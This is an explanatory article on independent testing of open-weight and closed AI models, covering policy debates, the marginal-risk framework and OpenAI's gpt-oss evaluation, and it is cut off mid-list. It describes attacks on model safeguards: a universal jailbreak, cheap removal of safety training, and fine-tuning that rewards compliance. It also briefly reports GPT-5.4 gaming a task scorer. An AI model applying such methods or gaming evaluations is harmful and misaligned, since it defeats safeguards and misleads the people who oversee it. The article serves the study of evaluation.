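# Independent evaluation of open and proprietary AI models

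## The dispute over open and proprietary models and the call for an impartial tester

Independent evaluation of AI models is testing by people who neither built the model nor answer to the company that did. For the most powerful models, evaluators mainly test for severe risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, and how well its safeguards hold. Developers already test for these things themselves. One reason for the call for outside testers is a long dispute over whether developers should publish their models for anyone to download or keep them on their own servers. Each side considers the other's preferred kind of model more dangerous and distrusts the other's evidence. This has led to the proposal that an impartial body test both kinds by the same methods.

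### Two kinds of model

The models behind chatbots and coding assistants consist mostly of weights, which are numbers learned in training that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them. The developer of a proprietary, or closed, model keeps the weights private, and other people use the model, if at all, through a website or an API (an interface through which their software sends requests to the developer's servers).

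Models vary in how open they are. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, surveyed the dispute while the US Commerce Department was preparing its 2024 report on open weights. It noted that some developers publish their training data, code and documentation as well as the weights, while others publish little beyond the weights. Many attach licences that restrict use, as Meta did with Llama 2, so "open source", which has ten formal criteria in software, is often the wrong term for these models.

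Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. The developer cannot see who is using the copies or for what, and people running older or altered copies may never install its later fixes. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning, a further round of training that costs far less than the first, can remove the refusals. Separate filters that screen questions and answers work only if the person running the copy switches them on.

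The developer of a closed model has more defences against misuse. It can screen requests, suspend accounts, restrict who may fine-tune, and change the model when someone finds a vulnerability. These defences also fail. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a "universal jailbreak" in the company's closed model GPT-5.5. This single pattern of attack got the model to produce forbidden cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

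The same control keeps outsiders from examining a closed model's weights. They can query the model, but it may change between one test and the next. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024), a joint statement published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, names frequent and opaque version changes as one reason evaluators struggle to repeat each other's results. It also questions how often the theoretical safety advantage of closed models appears in practice, since developers apply their monitoring unevenly and tell the public little about it.

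### Why the argument stalled

CSET traced both the main benefits and the main risks of open models to the fact that anyone can inspect and alter the weights. Each side of the dispute therefore has a good case.

Supporters of open models argue that more people can look for flaws in them, and open-source software has a long record of becoming more secure that way. University groups and small firms can also build on models they could not afford to train. Another argument concerns power. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that proprietary systems that would "soon mediate everyone's digital diet" posed a considerably greater short-term danger than any imagined catastrophe from open ones. These arguments have limits, because weights alone do not let anyone reproduce a model, many researchers lack the computing power to study a large one seriously, and a flaw in a neural network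 can be harder to patch than a bug in ordinary software.

The case for restriction rests on misuse and irreversibility. Fraudsters, makers of sexual deepfakes, hackers and hostile states can all use a published model without the resources to train one and without a company monitoring them. A developer that wrongly withholds a model can still publish it later, but it cannot undo a release. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, accepted that open release had served most software and most AI well, but argued that for some highly capable models "likely to be developed in the near future" the risks could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. The two camps were often arguing about different models, with supporters of open release citing the record so far and supporters of restriction citing systems that nobody had yet built. They also measured risk against different baselines.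 "Marginal risk" is the risk a model adds beyond what closed models and older technology already make possible, so a model that explains something dangerous adds little if a web search explains it too.

The interests of companies and governments made the dispute worse. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent defender of open models, accused lobbyists for large companies of talking up the dangers of AI so that governments would require licences, and said that some of those companies would prefer not to face open-source competition. Defenders of open models can also be suspected of self-interest. LeCun's employer was a leading publisher of open weights, and CSET pointed out that established companies may use the community that grows up around open models to entrench their position. Governments have stakes too. In Washington's case, open weights help American researchers and allies but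 also reach China.

Better evidence might have broken the deadlock, but there was little of it. Most of the disputed effects were ambiguous or hard to quantify, so people fell back on their original concerns. In an example from Bateman and colleagues, some participants care most about present harms with known victims, such as fake intimate images of real women, while others care most about a possible future loss of human control over AI. A careful study of one of these problems does not change the minds of people worried about the other.

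Their statement was an attempt to move beyond the two camps. Carnegie had gathered people from AI companies, universities and civil society in Bellagio, Italy, in April 2024, and eighteen of them signed the text that July. The signatories held that open and closed models both had legitimate roles and would continue to coexist, so the question was where to draw lines in particular cases. For a small number of models, mostly future ones, they favoured "precautionary friction", such as a staged release or a period in which only selected outsiders had access. They also wrote that they lacked compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that, in retrospect, it clearly should not have. They called this judgement tentative because nobody yet knew how to assess a model's overall impact, and it concerned the models of mid-2024. They also announced that the ideological conflict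 was receding, but an open letter in 2026 and Anthropic's reply to it showed that this was premature.

The signatories recorded disagreement on one matter that bears on the idea of an impartial tester. Some people in the debate hoped that better evaluations would show how close a model had come to a danger zone. Others expected people to keep disputing where the danger zone lies, however good the measurements became. An outside tester can help measure how close a model is to the zone, but it has no special authority to decide where the zone lies.

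### Anthropic's proposal of March 2024

Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed and which was one of the companies with most at stake, had asked for such a tester four months before the Carnegie statement. *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) argued that the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy was not enough. The policy committed Anthropic to test its models for misuse and accidents and to deploy only those that passed, but it left the decision with a single private firm. Food, medicine, cars and aircraft all have to meet safety standards that someone other than the maker enforces, and Anthropic wanted something similar for the largest AI models. It expected such testing to become a legal requirement eventually.

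Under the two-stage scheme, companies would first run a fast automated screen for a wide range of risks, tuned to favor false alarms over missed dangers. If the screen found a possible problem, a more thorough test would follow, probably with human experts trying to elicit the capability from the model. The regime would cover only the most computationally intensive systems, and the law would mandate only a small set of tests. Anthropic named national security as an area where outside testing already made sense, to check whether a model could meaningfully speed up the making of a bioweapon or carry out a complex cyberattack.

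The company thought that the vast majority of existing systems, perhaps all of them, were safe to publish as open models. It stressed that developers would have to release more capable models with strong guarantees only if those models turned out to enable serious harm. A closed developer that discovered a dangerous misuse could add filters to block it, or check customers' identities before letting them fine-tune the model. An open developer would have to train the model against the misuse and make that training withstand other people's attempts to undo it.

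The last demand is much harder to meet than the others. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, had described a standard that closed models could more or less meet with known tools but that open models could meet only after a technical advance. It acknowledged the conflict of interest, writing that it was "not an impartial actor here" and had no legitimacy to say what should be acceptable in an open model. So it proposed that third parties broadly accepted as legitimate develop the tests, and that they or other trusted bodies define a narrow list of serious misuses. The tests would apply both to models behind an API and to models with published weights.

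Anthropic also addressed the charge of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules that govern them to their own advantage. It admitted that ideas about open models, including those in its own post, were prone to this. It argued that testing capacity outside the large companies makes capture less likely, whereas industry-led consortia tend to favour expensive compliance that only big firms can afford. This is a fair answer as long as the tester is independent of those companies, but it does not solve the problem of cost. Anthropic acknowledged that an accurate safety test will favour rich developers if it is hard to run, and that an easy test will achieve nothing if it measures the wrong thing.

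### Who counts as a third party, and what they test

Anthropic used "third party" loosely. Its list of possible testers included universities, governments and private companies, and its example of a private company was Gryphon Scientific, a firm it had hired. The usual terms now distinguish first-party evaluation, done by the developer, from second-party evaluation, done by a contractor the developer hires, and third-party evaluation, done by someone independent of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places all three on a spectrum of independence, and in practice many testers fall between the categories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an independent organisation needs the developer's consent to see non-public information, which usually means a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees.

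The complaint against first-party testing is easy to state. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop that October, has Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objecting that companies write their own tests and then "grade themselves". A positive case for outsiders came from California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable models, in September 2024, and in the same month asked a group of scholars for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, gave three reasons for third-party evaluation:

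- scale, because thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs or hires;
- diversity, because developers come from a narrow range of places and backgrounds, often not those that AI harms most;
- independence, because an assessor without commercial or contractual ties to the developer can speak more freely.

*FLARE-AI* adds speed, since outside researchers can react quickly when a new problem appears.

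Independence is the only item on that list that supports having a single impartial body. Scale and diversity favour a crowd, and a government institute has neither. But the crowd can work only on what is publicly available, and even then many AI companies' terms of service forbid safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise of protection for work in good faith. The restrictions mostly affect the study of closed models, because a developer can close a researcher's account but cannot delete a copy of the weights from the researcher's computer.

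What the outsider measures also matters. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large developers, divides risk assessment into capabilities and mitigations. A capability test measures what a model can do for a determined user. If the model refuses, the tester learns little about what it can do. A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get past the model's refusals, filters and monitoring.

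The risk from a closed model depends on both its capability and safeguard results, because a dangerous capability poses less risk behind strong safeguards than behind weak ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a determined user can remove its refusals, so the safeguard result loses much of its value and any assessment of risk must rest mostly on the capability result. A finding that an open model refuses less often than a closed one does not show whether it is more capable. Partisans in the dispute may be tempted to quote whichever result supports their side.

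### Six conditions for an impartial tester

One standard for evaluators, AEF-1, calls for sufficient access, adequate resources, freedom in analysis and openness about methods. A tester would need somewhat more to satisfy both sides of this dispute. The literature and the dispute itself suggest six conditions: competence, access, independence, the same methods for both kinds of model, publication, and consequences.

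Competent testing takes more than running a published set of questions. Much depends on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out all that a model can do. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and was still rising at the top of the range. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the model. Testers can also overestimate a model. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task an AI system can complete, first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted the runs in which the model gamed the scoring.

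Open and proprietary models differ most in how much access testers have. Testers of an open-weight model have the model itself and can run, probe and retrain it, though the training data and the developer's internal records may still be secret. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of closed models rely on public information and public products, and that a developer that grants more access can strongly influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes. Their plan for auditing AI companies, one of the fullest proposals for outside scrutiny, covers only closed-weight models because they designed it largely to overcome access problems that open weights do not always present.

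*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence as freedom to choose methods, interpret results and report them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. It adds two practical requirements, that evaluators can run and repeat the tests themselves and that they have the means to continue over time. Its example is a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and no document shows Kenya running a model. Kenya was credited as a co-author, but nothing indicates that it could have done the evaluation alone.

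Government testers are not necessarily independent either. Bateman and colleagues warned that public testers might fall under the influence of the industry they assess, that few states were able to carry out useful evaluations, and that political leaders might politicise the results. Funding can also affect independence, so Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know whether a developer pays its evaluator and whether it limits what the evaluator may disclose.

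Applying the same methods to open and proprietary models is more complicated than it sounds. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, offers guidance for third-party evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance recommends always scoring every model by the same criteria. Prompts and settings can differ when the aim is to find out what each model is capable of, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities.

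Open and closed models are also hard to compare because a real attacker can fine-tune an open model on a dataset built for misuse, a possibility Anthropic raised in a footnote to its 2024 post, but usually cannot do the same to a closed one. A tester who fine-tunes only the open model reproduces what attackers can do, but that model's supporters will say the test was rigged. Prompting both models without fine-tuning either treats them equally but probably understates the open model's risk. Neither choice is wrong, but a report that doesn't state and explain its choice won't convince anyone who doesn't already agree with it.

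Testers have good reason to publish their evidence, since neither camp has enough trust to accept a verdict without it. But UK AISI, the British institute, has noted a tension between openness about methods and the need to keep others from reproducing dangerous capabilities, and considers it an open question how much to share. National security tests may have to stay largely secret. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which attacks devised against one language model worked on many others, so a full account of how testers broke an open model could help someone break a closed one. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted version of the report, and giving the complete report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

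Last, somebody has to act on the result. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to share certain test results with the government but, as Bateman and colleagues noted, did not specify what decision, if any, the results would inform. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have voluntarily fixed safety problems that the British and American institutes found before release. Timing matters much more with open weights. Finding a flaw after release can help warn defenders and improve the next version, but it cannot change the copies already in circulation. To change what reaches the public, testers must examine the model before release, when it is still closed and outsiders can test it only if the developer gives them access.

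## The marginal-risk framework and the US review of open weights in 2024

In early 2024, twenty-five researchers tried to give both camps a common way of arguing about misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk and set out six steps for assessing it. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other people adapt to many uses.) Five months later, the US Commerce Department relied on the same idea when it advised President Biden not to restrict open weights.

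About half of the authors worked at universities, but the group was not neutral, because others worked at Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, which all had a stake in open models or open software. The paper lists these employers and names its funders as a Schmidt Futures programme, a private foundation and a Stanford grant scheme.

### Six steps for one kind of misuse

The procedure comes from threat modelling in computer security and deals with one kind of misuse at a time. The paper applies it to automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to search other software for flaws.

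1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who the attackers are and what resources they have. In this case they range from lone hackers to groups with a state behind them.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers automated this search long before language models, using fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit. They also start with an advantage, because an attacker needs only one working flaw while a defender has to worry about all of them.
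3. Describe the defences that exist already. Defenders run the same tools on their own code and patch what they find. They layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose the whole system, and some companies pay outsiders for reporting bugs.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. The authors knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to find flaws automatically. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for the purpose, but it was unclear whether open models powered them. A closed developer can watch for misuse, but a request to find the bugs in some code looks much the same from an attacker as from a programmer. When the authors showed a function with a known flaw to ChatGPT, which is closed, and to Llama 2, which is open, both found it.
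5. Ask how easily defenders can respond to new risk. Language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzing tool, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

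On this basis they judged the marginal risk of open models in finding software flaws to be low at that time. They called the analysis preliminary and noted that writing malware would need a separate analysis, although people often grouped both under "cyber risk".

The same six steps gave the opposite result for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them with cruder technology. But open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and someone with no technical skill could then run the result on a laptop or phone. Closed developers could at least enforce limits on their own services. There were already real victims, and since nobody could recall the models, the paper considered it more promising to remove the specially tuned versions and the images from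 online platforms. It judged the marginal risk considerable, which shows that the framework does not automatically favour open models.

### What the earlier studies left out

The paper then checked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse against the six steps. Only the study on child sexual abuse material covered all six.

Most of the gaps concerned what happens before or after the model is used. A 2023 study of spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to their targets) showed that language models could help write the emails, but not that the emails would get past spam filters. A study of disinformation measured how much propagandists could save on writing but left out the cost of distribution, such as running fake accounts, which the authors thought was probably the larger expense. A study of whether untrained people could obtain pandemic viruses with a model's help did not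 compare that help with what they could find online. The authors cited two other studies from early 2024 in which a language model did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

The survey was small and somewhat unfair as a test. It used one study per topic, which cannot represent a field, and the authors did not require the studies they picked to have compared open models with anything. The voice-cloning study dated from 2019. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that a gap did not make a study wrong, only insufficient by itself to show that open models had increased the risk. Such a study also does not show that the increase is small.

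Some readers still took "marginal" to mean "small". When the authors discussed the paper in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, one commenter suggested they ask a company that had lost $25 million to a deepfake of its finance chief whether the risk was low. The authors replied that they did not mean the risk was low, and agreed that it "should be proactively assessed".

Another exchange there concerned phishing. The authors said they had first assumed that closed models were easier to safeguard but had changed their minds. They argued that the text of a phishing email can look harmless, since the harm lies in the link or attachment, and that a model that refused to write persuasive personal emails would be useless to marketers. A reader replied that the operator of a closed service has the customer's login details and all their requests, and can compare them with other customers'. Both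 points are fair, and they affect the result a good deal, because the better a closed developer's monitoring works, the more risk an open model adds by comparison.

### Choosing the baseline

Marginal risk is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{marginal risk} = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{open model}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{baseline})$$

The baseline is whatever people would use if the open model did not exist. The estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on this baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attempts at a harmful task, 20 succeed with only web search, 30 with a closed model that people sometimes manage to jailbreak, and 35 with an open model.

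| Baseline | Successes with the baseline | Successes with the open model | Added by the open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 35 | 15 (1.5 percentage points) |
| Closed model, sometimes jailbroken | 30 | 35 | 5 (0.5 percentage points) |

The model raised successes by 75% over web search and by about 17% over a closed model. Critics of open models can truthfully cite the first figure and supporters the second without disagreeing about any measurement.

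The right baseline depends on the purpose. The closed model is the natural comparison for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights or sell access to it. Web search is the better baseline for judging what AI as a whole has added. An impartial tester has to choose the baseline before testing begins, preferably in public, because a tester who chooses it after seeing the results can reach whichever conclusion they like.

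The figure of 5 also doesn't show whether 30 successes with the closed model are tolerable. If each success were a serious attack, the closed model would already add ten attacks compared with web search, and a finding of small marginal risk for the open model would offer little reassurance. Kapoor and colleagues argued that analysts should check how well a closed model's safeguards work rather than assume that a closed release is safer.

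The example leaves out two complications. First, it holds the number of attempts at 1,000, but a free model that nobody monitors might attract more people. If attempts rose to 1,200 at the same success rate, the open model would yield 42 successes, 12 more than the closed one. Second, even with 1,000 independent attempts per model, the standard error of the difference is about 8 successes, so a measured difference of 5 could easily be due to chance. Real trials with human volunteers are usually far smaller, so a result of "no significant difference" may only mean that the trial was too small to detect one.

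A developer can also use existing models as the baseline, but that baseline rises with each release. OpenAI made this comparison for its open model gpt-oss, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* called it "a moving target".

The authors did not offer the framework as a way to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of openness, and it covers only the kinds of harm people have already thought of.

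### The Commerce Department's review

The executive order of October 2023 also required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to the president on powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), appeared in July and drew largely on this feedback. It reviewed arguments and published research but did not evaluate models.

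The order limited the review to "dual-use" models, which it defined as those with at least tens of billions of parameters that posed serious security risks or could easily be modified to pose them. NTIA saw that size was a poor guide. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. People were also using models well below the threshold to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. The formal scope therefore excluded many of the models used for the kind of misuse where Kapoor and colleagues had found the clearest marginal risk.

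The agency adopted a stricter version of their test. A risk counted as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from comparable closed models, from smaller AI models, and from other technology such as search engines. For any policy that would restrict weights, it also had to exceed the risk from open models already in circulation, because a restriction could not recall those. If an earlier open model in the invented example had produced 33 successes, the new one would add only 2. The agency warned that the existence of unsafe models did not make it wise to publish another equally unsafe one.

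The evidence on the worst harms was limited. The chapter *Public Safety* reported that removing the safety training from a version of Llama 2 cost less than $200. But it stated that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet. It added that information might not be the main obstacle, since a weapon-maker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It found the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear and suggested that help with phishing might matter most in the near term. It also listed cyber defence as a benefit of open weights.

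These findings describe the models of early 2024. NTIA warned that models with much better multi-step reasoning might pose new risks, and developers have since published reasoning models with open weights, including DeepSeek's R1. In its 2026 tests, the UK institute found cyber abilities well beyond those that NTIA had to consider. This casts doubt on Kapoor and colleagues' assumption of a stable balance between attack and defence. The method can still be useful, but the 2024 results are not good evidence about current models.

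### Why the agency chose monitoring

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to act, or leaving them alone and perhaps promoting them. It chose monitoring because the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled out a future need for them.

Restricting open weights would hamper research on the models, including research needed to assess their risks, and might drive investment and talent abroad. It would also achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing weights, and some commenters argued that the First Amendment protected publication. A hands-off policy, however, would limit the government's ability to see risks developing or prepare for them.

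Monitoring required a capacity that the agency said the government did not have. It asked for:

- standard methods for testing and auditing, and criteria for deciding which models should undergo testing before anyone publishes their weights;
- a list of possible risks, each with measurable warning signs, thresholds and a set of possible responses;
- specialists in technology, law and social science, with access to both open and closed models.

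An appendix illustrated how thresholds might work for weapons. One scale measured how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to an average adult's education, and another measured how hard the materials were to get. If someone with a relevant master's degree could make the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sold without legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If making it required a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, they would do nothing. The agency offered these thresholds only as a template.

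NTIA acknowledged that under its plan, the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model had been released. It proposed using closed models as an early warning, because the leading ones usually gain an ability before open models do. The agency called this interval the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it. It also wanted audits of the most advanced closed models, partly to learn what open models would soon be able to do.

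This approach then depends on how much time passes between a new ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one. The agency spoke of "months or years". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that proposes different levels of openness for different levels of risk, puts the gap at only a few months. In that time officials would have to notice the ability in the closed model, judge the danger, find the legal authority and restrict an open model before its release. They would probably need to have the experts on staff already.

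The government built part of what the agency asked for. The US AI Safety Institute already existed in 2024 and was planning to test leading models before and after release. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but the institute continued under a new name and tested both open and closed models. The broader system of warning signs and thresholds seems to have lagged. In August 2025, the AI Frontiers guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* was still urging the government to build up its capacity to monitor trends and spot emerging risks.

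Under a later federal framework, the government oversees how companies reduce the risks of their most capable models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* describes the framework as voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate face the threat of export controls or other intervention. The article argues that any reason for supervising the safety controls on closed models also applies to open ones. NTIA had wanted the government to monitor both kinds from the start.

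### Who has to prove what

Both the framework and NTIA left developers free to publish until someone showed substantial added risk. Critics object that this proof may come only after the harm is done. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) develops this objection most fully. The paper does not oppose using evidence, but it argues that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation can make the evidence harder to get, because companies hold much of it and may produce it only if regulation requires them to.

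They also argue that the available evidence is skewed. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure. A record without disasters can also mislead, they argue, citing the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded. They compare some calls for more evidence about AI to claims by opponents of action on tobacco and climate change that the science was too uncertain.

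Casper and colleagues criticized a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, whose lead author, Rishi Bommasani, had also co-led the work on the marginal-risk framework. The article called for research on the marginal risk of AI in each area of concern. Casper and colleagues found this goal too vague because nobody had said how much research would be enough, and noted that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative. They also reported that five of the seventeen researchers had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A general note about unlisted affiliations was later added to the article. Two of the five also co-wrote the framework paper. These ties are a good reason to check the argument, but they don't show that it is wrong.

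Bommasani and his co-authors had partly answered the objection in advance. The seventeen asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for lighter measures such as reporting and testing. The framework paper called for public funding of research independent of developers, and its authors told readers that risks should be assessed proactively. This answers the charge that they wanted everyone to wait for a catastrophe, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of timing. They still wanted further intervention to follow once research had reduced the uncertainty, and published weights stay public whatever the research finds.

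Others have taken firmer positions on the burden of proof. The AI Frontiers commentary argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only if there is confident evidence of unacceptable risk. It claimed in 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages", which is much harder to defend given later models. *Beyond the Binary* puts the burden on developers, arguing that they should open a model only as far as credible evidence shows they can mitigate the risks.

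The difference matters most when a test is inconclusive, as many will be. In the invented trial, the open model's 5 extra successes could have been due to chance. The developer may still publish under the first rule, because nobody has shown an added risk with confidence, but under the second it has to wait until someone shows that the risk is under control.

There is more agreement about producing the evidence. The AI Frontiers commentary opposes restrictions but accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain third-party evaluations before release and share the findings with the American or British institute. Casper and colleagues also want governments to start with rules that bring evidence to light.

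## OpenAI's gpt-oss and outside review of an open release

In August 2025 OpenAI, a leading developer of closed models, published the weights of two text-only language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence. It had postponed the release in July to do more safety testing, according to the publication Transformer. Before the release, its researchers trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and hacking, measured the results and asked outsiders to check the method.

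### Imitating a capable attacker

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of gpt-oss. Developers of open models had tended to report how often their model refused unsafe requests, but that figure describes only the released version, which a determined attacker can retrain. The researchers called their procedure malicious fine-tuning.

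OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that meet a chosen goal. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests nearly eliminated refusals without reducing the model's general ability. The researchers then trained two specialist versions, one on biology with a web browser and the other on hacking puzzles. They published only a general account of the training and kept the altered weights private.

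The researchers compared gpt-oss with a risk threshold and with models that people could already use. The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. The closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below High. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public version. The open models were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

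The team lacked the capacity to also fine-tune the rival open models and mostly tested them without a browser, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. The error therefore runs against the conclusion that suited OpenAI, which is the better direction for an error when testers can't treat every model alike.

### What the tests found

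The biology tests used written questions, most of them harmless stand-ins for steps that a weapon-maker would find difficult. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the paper by Wallace and colleagues give these comparisons with human experts:

| Test | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | The released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused; the fine-tuned version beat the experts |
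| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | All models beat 63% and none beat 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | All models beat the average |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert; 54% on a stricter baseline | All models fell below both |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | All models fell below it |

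In the first row, the released and retrained models have nearly the same weights. A report that gave only the zero would have described OpenAI's safety training accurately but misled readers about what someone could do with the downloaded weights.

The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on the multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge and below it on Wallace and colleagues' other in-house tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models, often by a small margin. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

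Fine-tuning achieved much less in hacking. After training on 264 puzzles from security competitions, the specialist version still scored 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional-level puzzles. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but might be detected doing so on a live system.

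OpenAI had also tried to keep some dangerous knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering hazardous biology from the training text and cutting several other biology datasets by about half. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not gone through the same cut. Wallace and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that an attacker might gain little by restoring the missing data. However, an open model needs protection that survives retraining, and halving the data did not visibly provide it.

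OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model stayed below High in both fields. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available in open models, without significantly advancing the frontier. They judged the added risk small, warned that the measurements were noisy, and said the findings had contributed to the decision to release the model.

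### Reviewing the methods

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist, to examine its method. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They mostly reviewed OpenAI's experiments rather than repeating them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) attributed this choice to the cost of the training and the shortage of suitable equipment and expertise outside the big AI companies. A weaker attempt by outsiders would probably have fallen well short of the worst case.

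That is a fair reason, since a weak attack on a model makes it look safer than it is. But the arrangement also left the reviewers dependent on OpenAI's measurements. SecureBio was a partial exception, because it tested a fine-tuned version itself, using benchmarks, design tasks and manual probing by experts. It found the model generally better than DeepSeek R1 but below o3 in reliability and depth.

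METR (2025) published an account of its role in the review eleven weeks after the release. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions that concerned catastrophic risk, that would improve the elicitation of dangerous capabilities or add tests, and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The first test transcripts METR received came from a trial of the method on o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards, so the reviewers could still influence them.

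OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the reviewers and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. METR made 17 of its own, marked 6 as urgent, and considers that OpenAI carried out 5 of those 6 and part of the other. OpenAI says it acted on 9 of METR's 17, while METR's table adds up to 8, perhaps because METR did not count the partial one.

Several of the changes affected the results directly. OpenAI fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and ran all the models again. It added training data on errors in protocols, created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not online, replaced an outdated virology test, and separated refusals from genuine failures in its reporting. It turned down three urgent recommendations:

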